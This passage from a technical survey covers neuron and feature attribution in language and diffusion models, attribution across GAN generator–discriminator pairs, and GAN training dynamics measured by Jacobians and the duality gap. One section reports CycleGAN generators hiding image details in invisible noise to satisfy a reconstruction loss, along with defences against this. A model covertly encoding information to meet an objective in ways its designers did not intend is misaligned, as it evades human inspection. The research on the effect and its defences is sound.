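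A group of neurons passes on a prompt if removing it gives a divergence of at least 0.7, and if keeping it while removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers gives at most 0.2. Removing the group along with those other neurons must also give at least 0.7, because otherwise those layers would not matter for the prediction. When testing whether a group is sufficient, the experimenters never remove a few "always on" neurons, which scored highly on more than a fifth of all prompts.

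One group is the six neurons for "an" mentioned earlier, which lie in six layers between layers 2 and 14 and promote words beginning with a vowel. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing these six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed almost nothing. Keeping these six neurons and four always-on ones, and removing the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, gave a median divergence of only 0.053.

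The six neurons can therefore produce nearly all of those MLP layers' effect on these prompts, though the attention layers and the other 26 MLP layers were still intact. Removing all the neurons in those layers except the always-on ones gave a median of 3.15, lower than the median from removing the six alone. So some of the damage from removing the six may come from other neurons in the same layers that push the output towards the wrong words.

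To study redundancy within the group, Shilov and colleagues kept every subset of the six neurons in turn on 100 prompts and set all other neurons in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones.

| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only the layer 5 and layer 14 neurons | 0.07 |
| All except the layer 5 and layer 14 neurons | 0.65 |
| Only the layer 14 neuron | 0.68 |
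| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest by itself, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference, as in the redundant pair. Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

At least one group passed the tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts. A single group passed for four or more layers together on 8.7% of prompts, and for twelve or more on 3.3%. Almost 90% of prompts remain unexplained even by the weakest standard. The computation on those prompts may involve too many neurons, or the method may have missed the right group. For example, the search covers only the last position in each prompt, so it cannot find neurons that process the numbers in a sum before the final symbol.

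Some groups pass by chance. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues randomly exchanged neurons between groups within each layer. The shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. The 3% baseline is fairly high, probably because the method tries many groups and combinations of layers on each prompt. Choosing neurons by activation alone covered less than 3%, and choosing them by gradient alone covered 6.3%. The product of activation and gradient did better than either.

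The groups mostly handle simple regularities. Of those that a language model classified, 42% handle common phrases such as "each other", 20% suppress particular words, and only 4% retrieve facts, copy from the text or do calculations. The classification may contain errors, but if it is roughly right, this evidence for neurons is strongest on grammar and set phrases. Attribution graphs of learned features are meant to explain more complex behaviour too, but no comparison on the same broad set of prompts shows which approach explains more of that behaviour.

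### Neurons and features in diffusion models

Diffusion models pose a difficulty that GANs do not. A GAN's generator runs once per image, so each neuron has a single activation map. A diffusion model runs the same network at every denoising step, so a neuron may process almost pure noise at one step and a nearly finished picture at another. With 20 steps and 512 neurons in a layer, there are 10,240 combinations of neuron and step to test.

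Ablating a neuron at every step shows its overall effect but not when it mattered. Ablating it at one early step changes the input to every later step, and those later steps may reduce or amplify the effect. An attribution therefore has to specify the step as well as the neuron. The effects of ablating a neuron at separate steps generally don't add up to the effect of ablating it at all of them, because the steps interact, as neurons within a layer do.

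Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, approached the problem with learned features. They trained one SAE for each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α, a text-to-image diffusion model built from transformer layers. Activations vary a great deal between steps because the amount of noise does. They therefore rescale the activations before the SAE processes them:

x′ = x · (1 + scale) + shift

The scale and shift depend on the denoising step, so one set of features can be used for all the steps. For example, if typical activations are five times as large at a late step as at an early one, a scale of −0.8 at the late step brings them to the same size.

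The improvement over an ordinary SAE was small. On validation data, the mean squared error fell from 0.0126 to 0.0102, and the cosine similarity between real and reconstructed activations rose from 0.962 to 0.964. The paper's headline error, on the order of 0.001, matches its training results, where the same model's error was 0.0025.

Huang and colleagues found features for parts of objects, such as an eagle's beak, for styles such as Rococo, and for spatial properties such as shadow and distance. Changing the features' coefficients removed Rococo ornament from a house while leaving the house in place, or made a boy look older. The evidence for these edits is a set of example pictures, whereas GAN Dissection counted affected pixels over thousands of images. Huang and colleagues concede that the best GANs still produce better edits. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts* demonstrates similar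 control, letting a user paint "animal opening its mouth" onto a dragon. Neither work shows that the model needs these features to produce the same content without intervention.

The rescaling also does not show which step produced a given part of the image. Huang and colleagues found that the learned features changed abruptly around the step where outlines appear, and that later changes refined the details. A feature may therefore affect the shape of a tree at one step and its leaves at another, even if it has the same label at both. The one-step generators that adversarial training produces from diffusion models avoid this problem because each of their neurons acts only once per image.

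## Tracing effects across two trained networks

Joining a trained generator to its discriminator gives a single network that turns random numbers into one score. If all the weights stay fixed, the methods described so far apply to that score as they do to any other output feature. The same methods also apply to a pair of generators in which one translates an image and the other translates it back.

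### From a generator neuron to the discriminator's score

As before, let r stand for the activations at one layer of the generator and x for the image that the later layers make from them. Let s be the discriminator's raw score for that image. Neuron i can affect s only through the pixels, so the chain rule gives its slope as a sum over every pixel p:

∂s/∂rᵢ = Σₚ (∂s/∂xₚ)(∂xₚ/∂rᵢ)

The first factor measures how strongly the discriminator responds to a pixel, and the second measures how strongly the neuron changes that pixel. Multiplying the slope by the activation gives the activation-times-gradient score, as in a single network.

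Suppose the image has two pixels and the neuron has an activation of 2. Each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the first pixel and 0.25 to the second. The discriminator's score rises by 1 per unit of the first pixel and falls by 4 per unit of the second. The slope of the score with respect to the activation is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−4) = −0.5, and multiplying it by the activation gives an attribution of −1. If both networks are linear in this range, ablating the neuron raises the score by 1, even though the neuron's effect on the first pixel increased the score.

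The raw score is better here than the probability computed from it, because the probability saturates near 0 and 1, where every neuron would seem unimportant.

Liu, Kothari and Alahi (2019), in *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks*, used this slope to improve finished images. They froze both networks, moved the activations at one layer of the generator a small step along the gradient that raised the discriminator's score, and reran the remaining layers. They repeated this until the score passed a threshold, such as the median score of real images. In their experience, a middle layer worked best, because changing pixels directly took many steps and changing the generator's random input allowed too little freedom. They report better samples from three kinds of GAN, so the discriminator's gradient carries useful information about the generator's hidden activations.

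A positive attribution means that the neuron raises this particular discriminator's score, which may not make the image look more realistic to a person. Even an ideal discriminator's output depends on how common an image is among real images compared with generated ones, not only on how realistic it looks. Suppose a generator draws perfect trees but puts them in 20% of its pictures, when only 10% of the real photographs have them, and otherwise matches the photographs. By the formula given earlier, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.33 for a picture with trees and 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53 for one without. A neuron that draws flawless trees would therefore tend to get a negative attribution.

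A trained discriminator's scores can depend on properties other than realism. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) used the published discriminator of StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN2, to score the real face photographs it had been trained on. Scores rose steadily with the image's brightness and redness. Raters described 74% of the 100 highest-scoring faces as white and none as Black. In a second set of about 1,000 photographs from an image search, long hair lowered men's scores, and Black men with long hair scored lowest. A generator neuron that brightens or reddens a face could therefore receive a positive attribution without making the face more lifelike.

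Grissom and colleagues argue that the training photographs cannot explain these preferences, because some of the highest-scoring colours are rare in those photographs. Rarity alone does not show this, because a high score can be correct for a rare colour if the generator produces it even more rarely. One would also need to know how often the generator produces each colour. Grissom and colleagues studied a single discriminator, and others may have different preferences.

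### Neurons that lower the score

Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, derived each generator neuron's contribution to the discriminator's output as part of an attempt to explain visual defects. Their networks use ReLU or a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them. For any one input, each neuron of this kind just multiplies its weighted sum by a constant, so the whole chain from a generator layer to the score reduces to a weighted sum:

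s = Σᵢ dᵢrᵢ

Here dᵢ combines all the later weights in both networks and is the slope from the chain rule above. The product dᵢrᵢ is the neuron's contribution. The contributions add up to the score if the constants of each layer are counted as one more entry.

They then worked out how one generator update changes the neuron. With the original loss from 2014, the neuron's activation changes by

η · D · dᵢ · ‖q‖²

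where η is the learning rate, D is the discriminator's output as a probability, and ‖q‖² is the sum of the squared activations in the layer before. For example, let η be 0.01, D be 0.5, dᵢ be −2, and the previous activations be 3 and 4. The change is 0.01 × 0.5 × (−2) × 25 = −0.25, so an activation of 1 falls to 0.75 and the contribution shrinks from −2 to −1.5. With a slope of +2, the activation would rise to 1.25.

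Training therefore pushes neurons that contribute negatively towards inactivity. Jeong and colleagues suggest that if a neuron's contribution is negative throughout training, the range of random inputs that activate it gradually shrinks. If part of that range remains, the neuron may produce a defect whenever an input falls inside it.

This would explain a pattern they had seen in trained generators, where neurons in defective parts of a picture were often active only in a narrow range of inputs. To measure how narrow the range was, they changed one random number at a time in each direction until the neuron's activation reached zero or the change reached a fixed limit, then fitted a parabola through the two end points and the starting point. If an activation of 2 falls to zero after a change of 1 in either direction, the parabola's leading coefficient is −2. If it takes a change of 10, the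 coefficient is −0.02. They averaged the coefficients over all the random numbers.

The measure needs no human labels or second network, and it predicted defects fairly well. For each of seven generators, the paper compared the 1,000 images with the strongest curvature, out of 10,000, with the 1,000 with the weakest. In all but the horse generator, the high-curvature images were less realistic by a separate measure of similarity to real photographs. Ablating 100 high-curvature units improved the affected images in five generators but made them worse in the two for bedrooms and churches. The paper does not report the effect of ablating 100 random units, which was an important control in GAN Dissection.

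The derivation covers a much simpler case than these experiments. It follows one image through one small update to one layer, with a fixed discriminator. In real training, an update averages over a batch, and the same neuron may raise the score of one image and lower that of another. The other layers and the discriminator change too, and normalisation layers break the simple weighted sum. The experiments measured curvature and image quality but not dᵢrᵢ, so they don't directly test whether the defective neurons were negative contributors. Jeong and colleagues describe the theoretical reason for the pattern as an open question.

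### An interaction across the boundary

The contribution dᵢrᵢ treats the discriminator as one block. To find out which discriminator neurons respond to what a generator neuron draws, one can use the pairwise interaction introduced for neurons in a single network. Take a generator neuron u and a discriminator neuron v, and record the score with each of them intact or ablated. The numbers in this table are invented:

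| | v intact | v ablated |
|---|---|---|
| u intact | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| u ablated | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The interaction is

I = 2.0 − 1.5 − 1.2 + 1.4 = +0.7

Ablating u lowers the score by 0.8 when v is intact but by only 0.1 when v is also ablated. Most of u's effect on the score therefore depends on v, which suggests that v acts partly on what u produces. Ablating v lowers the score by 0.5 when u is intact but raises it by 0.2 when u is also ablated.

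A positive interaction alone does not show that v detects what u draws, because removing u can also add something to the image. When Bau and colleagues removed tree units from a church generator, walls and windows appeared in the gaps. If u draws a tree, the interaction could be positive because v responds to the tree or because v lowers the score for the wall that replaces it. Recording v's activation on both images, and locating the part of the picture it responds to, would help separate the two explanations.

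The baseline for v also needs more thought than it would in a single network. The mean activation of v may differ substantially between real and generated images, because training rewards the discriminator for telling them apart. The measured interaction could therefore depend on which mean is used to ablate v. Pairing the units of one 512-unit layer in each network already gives 262,144 pairs, so the experimenter would also need to use gradients to choose candidates and test random pairs for comparison.

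No published measurement of this kind appears to exist. Jeong and colleagues' formula comes closest, but it stops at the discriminator's output. One reason may be that researchers have found the generator more interesting. Bau and colleagues chose to study the generator because they thought it has to represent the whole scene, while the discriminator learns only to tell real images from fake ones.

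### What the final discriminator leaves out

The generator's weights are the result of many thousands of small updates, each computed using the discriminator as it was at that step. The final discriminator was used only for the last update. If an early discriminator trained the generator to make trees green, the final one may never receive a blue tree and may have no useful response to one. A generator neuron with a small attribution under the final discriminator could therefore have developed under strong training pressure from an earlier one.

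The final discriminator can detect mostly the errors that the generator still makes. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (2018) uses the trained discriminator to filter out bad samples, and discusses why the generator did not learn from this remaining information during training. Part of the explanation is that both networks have limited capacity, and that training can change the distribution of images only by adjusting weights. Attribution through the final pair is therefore better suited to finding the sources of remaining errors than to reconstructing how the generator learned.

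A rise in the discriminator's score after ablation could also be a mistake, because an ablated generator produces images unfamiliar to the discriminator. Liu and colleagues warn that a discriminator tends to overfit to the generator's current images and can be unreliable on others, so it may classify a badly altered image as real. They dealt with this by training the discriminator further on their altered images.

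Researchers often have no discriminator to examine. *Refining Deep Generative Models via Discriminator Gradient Flow* (2020) notes that developers usually discard it after training, since generating images requires only the generator. Some publish both networks, as NVIDIA did with StyleGAN3.

The discriminator may also respond to traces that people cannot see. In *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* (2020), an attack that repeatedly adjusted the image along the discriminator's gradient needed fewer than four steps on average to fool an ordinary discriminator, and the altered images looked the same as the originals. *Rob-GAN* (2018) argues that a generator can exploit such weaknesses during training, and that it easily finds a new deceptive pattern once the discriminator learns to recognise the last one. A neuron with a high attribution might therefore contribute a faint texture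 rather than a recognisable object. One can check this by adding a little noise to the image, or blurring it slightly, before passing it to the discriminator. If the neuron's effect on the score disappears, it probably depended on such a trace.

### A hidden signal between two generators

The clearest example of an invisible trace comes from CycleGAN, a method that trains two generators to translate between two kinds of image. One turns aerial photographs into maps, for instance, and the other turns maps into photographs. The training images do not come in matching pairs. Each generator has its own discriminator, and a further loss penalises the pair if an image comes back changed after a round trip:

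|P(M(x)) − x| + |M(P(y)) − y|

Here M makes a map from a photograph x, and P makes a photograph from a map y. The loss is meant to preserve the image's content, so that a road in the photograph becomes a road on the map.

A map leaves out the colour of roofs and the position of most trees, and many different photographs correspond to the same map, so converting a photograph to a map and back should lose these details. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found that a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps recovered them. In one new photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, yet the reconstructed photograph had all the dots in the right places. When the researchers increased the contrast of the map, a fine texture appeared in areas that had looked empty.

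To test whether the second generator relied on this texture, they added random noise n to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

change = E|P(M(x) + n) − P(M(x))|

The change was already close to its maximum when the noise had an amplitude of 3 out of 256 brightness levels, too small to see. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varied gradually from pixel to pixel, had much less effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint, fine-grained variations and not in the visible map.

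They also studied what the signal contained by editing a tree onto a grass field in two different places, translating both versions and recording how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstructed photograph contained both trees, so the encoding was almost additive, at least on this image. Adding one of the changes to the map of a different place did not reliably produce a tree and sometimes produced errors.

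Attribution here depends critically on which output feature is measured. Neurons in the first generator that carry the hidden signal would have almost no effect on the number of road pixels in the map, but a large effect on the reconstructed photograph. An experimenter who looked only at the map might conclude that these neurons do nothing. These neurons would probably also interact strongly with the neurons in the second generator that decode the signal, though Chu and colleagues did not look at individual neurons.

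Both generators contributed to this. The researchers could make the second generator produce a photograph of their choice by adding a barely visible pattern to almost any map. The pattern they needed became fainter as training went on, so the second generator was becoming more sensitive to such signals. The concealment arose without intent, because the loss rewarded accurate reconstruction by any route. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) still cites the case as an example of a network meeting its objective in a way its designers did not want.

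### Defences against the hidden signal

The noise test suggests a simple remedy, adding noise during training as well. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) adds noise to each translated image before the second generator receives it, so that a faint signal would no longer help. The paper also tests a "guess discriminator", which receives an original image and its reconstruction in random order and has to pick out the reconstruction. An ordinary discriminator has a harder task because it never compares a real image with a generated one that has the same content.

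They measured how much a reconstruction relied on hidden information. A map that labels the objects in a scene should contain only a few colours, so they replaced every pixel of the generated map with the nearest permitted colour and reconstructed the photograph again. If the second generator uses only the visible map, the error should hardly change. The table shows how much the error increased, and how accurately the model translated photographs into maps, for video game scenes and aerial photographs.

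| Version | Game: extra error | Game: accuracy | Aerial: extra error | Aerial: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 0.226 | 21.8 | 0.233 |
| With noise | 9.2 | 0.240 | 12.3 | 0.242 |
| With guess discriminator | 11.4 | 0.237 | 7.5 | 0.241 |

Both defences greatly reduced the reliance on hidden information, but the translations improved only slightly, so preventing the shortcut does not by itself teach the generators the right correspondence. A model trained on matching pairs reached accuracies of 0.404 and 0.301. UNIT, another model in the comparison, had an extra error of only 6.4 on the game scenes but an accuracy of 0.075, so a model with a low extra error can still produce very poor maps.

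Bashkirova and colleagues gave the reconstruction loss a much lower weight in the versions with the guess discriminator, so some of the improvement may come from that change. The noise version on aerial photographs kept the original weights, and its extra error still fell by nearly half.

They also translated between images of two animated people performing the same actions, where each image has one correct counterpart and no detail needs to be lost. The reconstructions were again very sensitive to noise, and training with noise reduced the sensitivity from 6.5 to 1.1. Hidden signals can therefore arise even when the two kinds of image don't differ in detail.

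Later defences mostly remove the fine variations before the second generator can use them. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) filters them out of generated microscope images of cell nuclei. Networks trained on the filtered images outlined nuclei better than those trained on ordinary CycleGAN images. Other defences blur or compress the image, or drop the half of the loss that depends on the impossible reconstruction.

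Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *StegoGAN*, instead gave the extra information a separate channel, an idea that Chu and colleagues had proposed in another form. A small network assigns each activation in the middle of the first generator a number between 0 and 1, according to whether its information has a counterpart in the other kind of image. A place name on a map, for example, has no counterpart in an aerial photograph. The first generator draws the image using only the information that has a counterpart, and the rest goes directly to the middle of the second generator. Noise added to the image discourages hiding information in it.

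StegoGAN is designed to stop generators from inventing things, such as place names on maps or tumours in brain scans, and in its tests it did this better than the models it was compared with. Its mask also helps with attribution because it shows which channels carry the extra information, and at which positions, whereas an ordinary CycleGAN mixes that information into the pixels. But the mask is learned, so confirming that the second generator depends on the marked activations would still require ablating them.

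### Feeding explanations back into training

Attribution across a pair of networks can also change how they train. In *xAI-GAN*, Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues (2020) used explanations of the discriminator's decisions to adjust the generator's updates. For each generated image, an attribution method gives every pixel a number m between 0 and 1, according to its importance for the discriminator's decision. The pixel's gradient g then becomes

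g′ = g + α · g · m

where α is a small constant. If two pixels both have a gradient of 0.2, α is 0.5, and only the first pixel matters to the decision, their new gradients are 0.3 and 0.2. The chain rule then carries the adjusted gradients back to the generator's neurons as usual. The researchers turned this on halfway through training, when the discriminator had learned enough for its explanations to be useful.

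The generator in an ordinary GAN already receives a separate gradient for every pixel, though they describe its feedback as a single loss value and present theirs as richer. The new method enlarges some of these gradients and never reverses their direction. One of the three attribution methods they tried, the saliency map, is computed from the discriminator's gradient, so it mainly gives extra weight to pixels whose gradients are already large. The other two, LIME and a fast approximation of SHAP, estimate importance in other ways and can add more information.

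On small images of handwritten digits and clothing, the method usually improved FID, the measure of image quality used earlier, here calculated with a different network to represent the images. The largest gain came from using SHAP with 35% of the clothing images, which lowered FID by about 23%, from 1.61 to 1.24. On the full set of digits, SHAP made FID slightly worse, raising it from 1.31 to 1.36. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the LIME version scored 210 with a fifth of the data, compared with 215 for a standard GAN with all of it. Both scores are very poor, so this result gives little evidence about generators that work well.

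Computing the explanations slowed training, which took about twice as long with saliency maps and about 35 times as long with LIME on the digits and clothing. Nagisetty and colleagues compared their method with a standard GAN and with data augmentation, but not with a version that shuffled the importance values among the pixels. Without that control, it is hard to tell whether the gains came from the content of the explanations or from uneven changes to the gradients. Any bias in the discriminator would also pass into the explanations. If brightness raises the discriminator's score for a face, as in StyleGAN3, this method could push the generator further toward brighter faces.

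## Measuring how two networks affect each other during training

Attribution through a trained generator and discriminator treats both networks' weights as fixed. During training, however, every update to one network changes the gradients the other receives next. The usual training records show little of this coupling, so researchers have developed other ways to measure it.

### Why loss curves are a poor guide

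In ordinary training, a falling loss means the network is improving, because the task stays the same. In a GAN, each network's loss also depends on its opponent's current state. If the generator's loss rises, its images may have become worse, or the discriminator may have become better at detecting the same errors.

The equilibrium value of V, −1.39, isn't a reliable sign of success either. V also takes this value if an untrained discriminator outputs ½ for every image and the generator produces pure noise.

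In *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) show that loss curves can be misleading. They trained small GANs to imitate clusters of points arranged in a ring. One run converged, one diverged and one ended in mode collapse, where the generator produces only part of the variety in the data. In the successful run, the discriminator's loss fell and the generator's rose before both levelled off. The two failed runs had similar curves, and the average loss was much lower in the diverging run than in the successful one.

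Ruthotto and Haber (2021), in *An Introduction to Deep Generative Modeling*, agree that the objective's value during training is not a useful measure of the generator's quality. They note that the best option is often to look at a few generated samples, although a small sample can easily miss a partial mode collapse.

### A game with one weight per player

A very small game shows how coupling alone can prevent training from settling. Suppose that each player has a single weight and that

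V = θφ

The first player changes θ to minimise V, and the second changes φ to maximise it. The equilibrium is θ = φ = 0, where neither player can gain by moving alone. The slope of V is φ with respect to θ, and θ with respect to φ. If both players take a step of size h at the same time, the new weights are

θ′ = θ − hφ

φ′ = φ + hθ

With h = 0.1 and a start at θ = 1 and φ = 0, the weights go to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2), and continue around the equilibrium. Their squared distance from it after each step is

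(θ − hφ)² + (φ + hθ)² = (1 + h²)(θ² + φ²)

The distance therefore grows by a factor of √1.01 per step, or about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. The weights complete a circuit roughly every 63 steps, while V swings between positive and negative values. Each update moves one weight in the right direction for the other weight's current value, but that other weight also changes.

When the two networks take turns updating, as in the training rounds described at the start, the rotation continues but the distance stops growing. In the same game, the distance stays between about 0.98 and 1.03 indefinitely.

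### The Jacobian of the joint update

Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, analysed such behaviour by treating the two networks' updates as one. They combined the generator's weights θ and the discriminator's weights φ into a single list and considered the direction v in which the whole list moves. The Jacobian J records how each part of v changes when each weight changes slightly. For the original GAN objective, it has four blocks:

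| | Effect of changing θ | Effect of changing φ |
|---|---|---|
| On the generator's update | −∂²V/∂θ² | −∂²V/∂φ∂θ |
| On the discriminator's update | ∂²V/∂θ∂φ | ∂²V/∂φ² |

The diagonal blocks describe how each network's update depends on its own weights. The other two blocks contain the coupling. If they were zero, a small change in one network would not affect the other's next update.

For V = θφ, each block is a single number, and J has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The diagonal entries are zero, so the game has only coupling terms. One simultaneous step multiplies the weights by I + hJ, where I is the identity matrix. For h = 0.1, this matrix has rows (1, −0.1) and (0.1, 1).

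The eigenvalues of J describe how the weights move near an equilibrium. For an eigenvalue a + bi, the weights move towards the equilibrium if a is negative and away from it if a is positive, and b gives the speed of rotation. Here the eigenvalues are ±i, so the weights circle the equilibrium without moving towards or away from it. The weights of a network that minimises a single loss cannot circle a minimum like this, because the Jacobian is symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues.

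Even when a is negative, the steps must be small enough. Mescheder and colleagues show that training converges locally only if

h < 2|a| / (a² + b²)

for every eigenvalue. If b is 1, the limit is about 0.2 for a = −0.1 but only 0.02 for a = −0.01. Fast rotation with weak attraction therefore requires very small steps, which make training slow.

To strengthen the attraction, they proposed consensus optimisation, which gives both players the additional goal of minimising γL, where L is half the squared length of the joint gradient v and γ sets the term's weight. In the small game, L is ½(θ² + φ²), so the term pulls both weights straight towards zero and the eigenvalues become −γ ± i. With γ = 0.1 and steps of 0.1, their distance from zero shrinks by about 0.5% per step and falls below 1% of its starting value within 1,000 steps.

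### Rotation in trained GANs

Mescheder and colleagues also looked for this pattern in real networks. They trained a generator and a discriminator, each with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, on points from eight small clusters arranged in a circle. With simultaneous updates, the generator jumped between clusters and had not converged after 20,000 steps. Near the equilibrium, most eigenvalues had real parts close to zero, as in the small game. Consensus optimisation made the real parts more negative, and the generator converged smoothly to all eight clusters.

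They compared consensus optimisation with ordinary alternating updates on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The losses fluctuated strongly with alternating updates and were almost constant with consensus optimisation. Yet the inception score, a measure of image quality and variety, rose at a similar rate and ended only slightly higher with consensus optimisation. Loss curves can therefore differ greatly even when the images are similar in quality and variety. The networks differed slightly, because only the version with alternating updates used batch normalisation.

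*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) confirms that consensus optimisation converges in a one-weight game like the one above, but notes that the method can also create new points of attraction that are not solutions of the original game. This can happen because the length of the joint gradient may have a local minimum that is small but not zero.

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested whether rotation also occurs with more realistic data. They introduced a measure called the path angle. To compute it, they draw a straight line between the joint weights from early and late in training, then measure the angle between this line and the joint gradient at points along it. If the solution only attracts the weights, the update points along the line towards the solution, and if the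 weights only rotate, the update is at right angles to the line.

In the game V = θφ, the point (0.5, 0) is halfway along the line from (1, 0) to the equilibrium at (0, 0). The update there changes only φ, so its angle to the line is 90°. Consensus optimisation with γ = 0.1 reduces the angle to about 84° by adding a small component towards the equilibrium.

Berard and colleagues trained GANs with two different losses and two optimisers on clusters of points, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They report significant rotation around the stable points in a variety of these GANs, so the phenomenon is not limited to toy games. A path angle covers only one line through a space with a huge number of dimensions, however, so they also calculated eigenvalues at the end of training. (Their signs are the reverse of those used here, so their stable points have eigenvalues with positive real parts.)

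These eigenvalues led to a more surprising result. Training reached stable points that were not minima of the generator's loss. They were saddle points, from which the generator could still lower its loss if the discriminator stayed fixed. A small change to the game shows how such a point can be stable:

V = θφ − 0.1θ² − 0.2φ²

If φ stays at 0, the generator's loss is −0.1θ², which falls as θ moves away from zero in either direction. But if θ moves to 0.5, the discriminator raises φ, and once φ exceeds 0.1, the generator's gradient reverses and pushes θ back. The eigenvalues are about −0.1 ± 0.95i, so the weights spiral in towards zero. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a rotating saddle, which would roll off if the saddle stopped turning.

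The generator's final weights may therefore be stable only because the discriminator keeps responding. An analysis of a frozen pair omits this response. Berard and colleagues conclude that reaching a true equilibrium may matter less than researchers had assumed, since their GANs performed well without one.

### The duality gap

The Jacobian describes small changes around one point. The duality gap instead measures how much either player could gain by switching to its best response:

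gap = max V(θ, φ′) − min V(θ′, φ)

The first term is the value the best possible discriminator φ′ achieves against the current generator. The second is the value the best possible generator θ′ achieves against the current discriminator. The gap is never negative and is zero only at an equilibrium.

Suppose θ and φ in the game V = θφ must stay between −1 and 1. At (0, 0), neither player can change V by moving alone, so the gap is 0. At (0, 1), V is also 0, but the first player could lower it to −1 by changing θ to −1, so the gap is 1. In general, the gap is |θ| + |φ|. As the weights circle the equilibrium, V passes through zero four times per circuit, but the gap never falls below the distance from the equilibrium.

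In *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018) proposed the gap as a counterpart to the test loss of an ordinary network. They proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the gap is at least as large as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated data, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions match. Their proof uses half of the usual objective, which has an equilibrium value of −log 2. The best discriminator against a given generator achieves −log 2 plus the divergence. A generator that reproduces the real data gets −log 2 or less against any discriminator, so the best generator does too. The gap is the difference between these two values, so it is at least as large as the divergence.

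Since nobody can search all possible networks, Grnarova and colleagues estimate the gap by further training:

1. Copy the discriminator and train the copy for a fixed number of steps against the frozen generator.
2. Copy the generator and train the copy in the same way against the frozen discriminator.
3. Compute V for each new pairing and subtract the second value from the first.

Training the GAN, training the copies and computing the final values each use separate data. The value from the first pairing, called the minimax loss, can also serve alone as a measure of the generator.

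On simple clusters of points, the estimated gap fell to zero in stable runs and was large or oscillated in unstable ones. When a generator of handwritten digits collapsed to a single class, the gap stayed flat but above zero. The experiments also compared four GANs on CIFAR-10. Spectral normalisation and gradient penalties both limit how abruptly the discriminator's output can change.

| GAN | FID | Duality gap | Correlation between the two |
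|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating loss | 28.65 | 2.36 | 0.32 |
| With spectral normalisation | 22.25 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| With spectral normalisation and gradient penalty | 23.46 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Wasserstein loss and gradient penalty | 72.23 | 4.53 | 0.87 |

The gap and FID rank the four GANs identically. Within the first GAN, however, the gap correlated poorly with FID, while the minimax loss had a correlation of 0.88 with it. Grnarova and colleagues suggest that this generator may have improved while its discriminator got worse. The gap measures the two networks together, so the minimax loss is the better choice for judging only the images.

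Neither measure requires a pretrained image network, so both also apply to other kinds of data. On simulated maps of the distribution of matter in the universe, the gap had a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.34 for FID, with errors in the power spectrum, a standard statistic in cosmology.

### When the estimated gap is wrong

Sidheekh and colleagues pointed out that the further training in steps 1 and 2 can fail to find a better opponent. Gradient descent stops wherever the slope is zero, which includes saddle points as well as equilibria. At (0, 0) in the modified game above, both slopes are zero, so neither copy moves and the estimated gap is 0. The true gap is 0.1, because the generator could lower V to −0.1 by moving to θ = 1 or θ = −1.

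They fix this by adding a little random noise to the copy's weights before training it. If the noise moves θ to 0.01, gradient descent then moves it to 1, revealing the missing 0.1. Near a true equilibrium, the copy should return to roughly where it started, so the estimate stays close to zero. They tested this on a game with two weights and a more complicated formula. At a point that was not an equilibrium, the original estimate was 0.00 and the corrected estimate was 49.217. At a true equilibrium, the two estimates were 0.001 and 0.002.

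They then trained several kinds of GAN on clusters of points and on images. The original estimate was usually close to zero whether training succeeded or failed, while the corrected one stayed clearly above zero in most failed runs. This contradicts Grnarova and colleagues, who found that the original estimate detects a stable mode collapse. The results may differ because the collapsed generators in the two studies were not equally close to a point with zero slope.

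The image experiments probably exaggerate the benefit of the correction. In many of them, Sidheekh and colleagues used at least ten times as much noise for the diverging run as for the successful one, and more noise tends to increase the estimate. They set the amount of noise according to the spread of the network's weights, which can be larger in a diverging run. In a separate test on the ring of clusters, they compared the runs at equal noise levels, and the estimate still rose more steeply for the failed ones.

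If Berard and colleagues are right that GANs that produce good images often end at saddle points of the generator's loss, even a correct estimate of the gap will often be above zero for these GANs.

Some games also have no equilibrium between single strategies. If θ and φ in V = θφ can only be −1 or 1, one player can always gain by switching, and the gap is 2 at all four combinations. Grnarova and colleagues note that an equilibrium still exists if players can mix strategies. In this game, each player would choose −1 or 1 with equal probability, which makes the average V zero whatever the opponent does. But a GAN normally consists of one generator and one discriminator. If no such pair is in equilibrium, the gap cannot reach zero, and a positive value doesn't show whether it comes from the training or from the game itself. Changes in the gap during a run are therefore easier to interpret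 than a single value.

### Changing one network and watching the other

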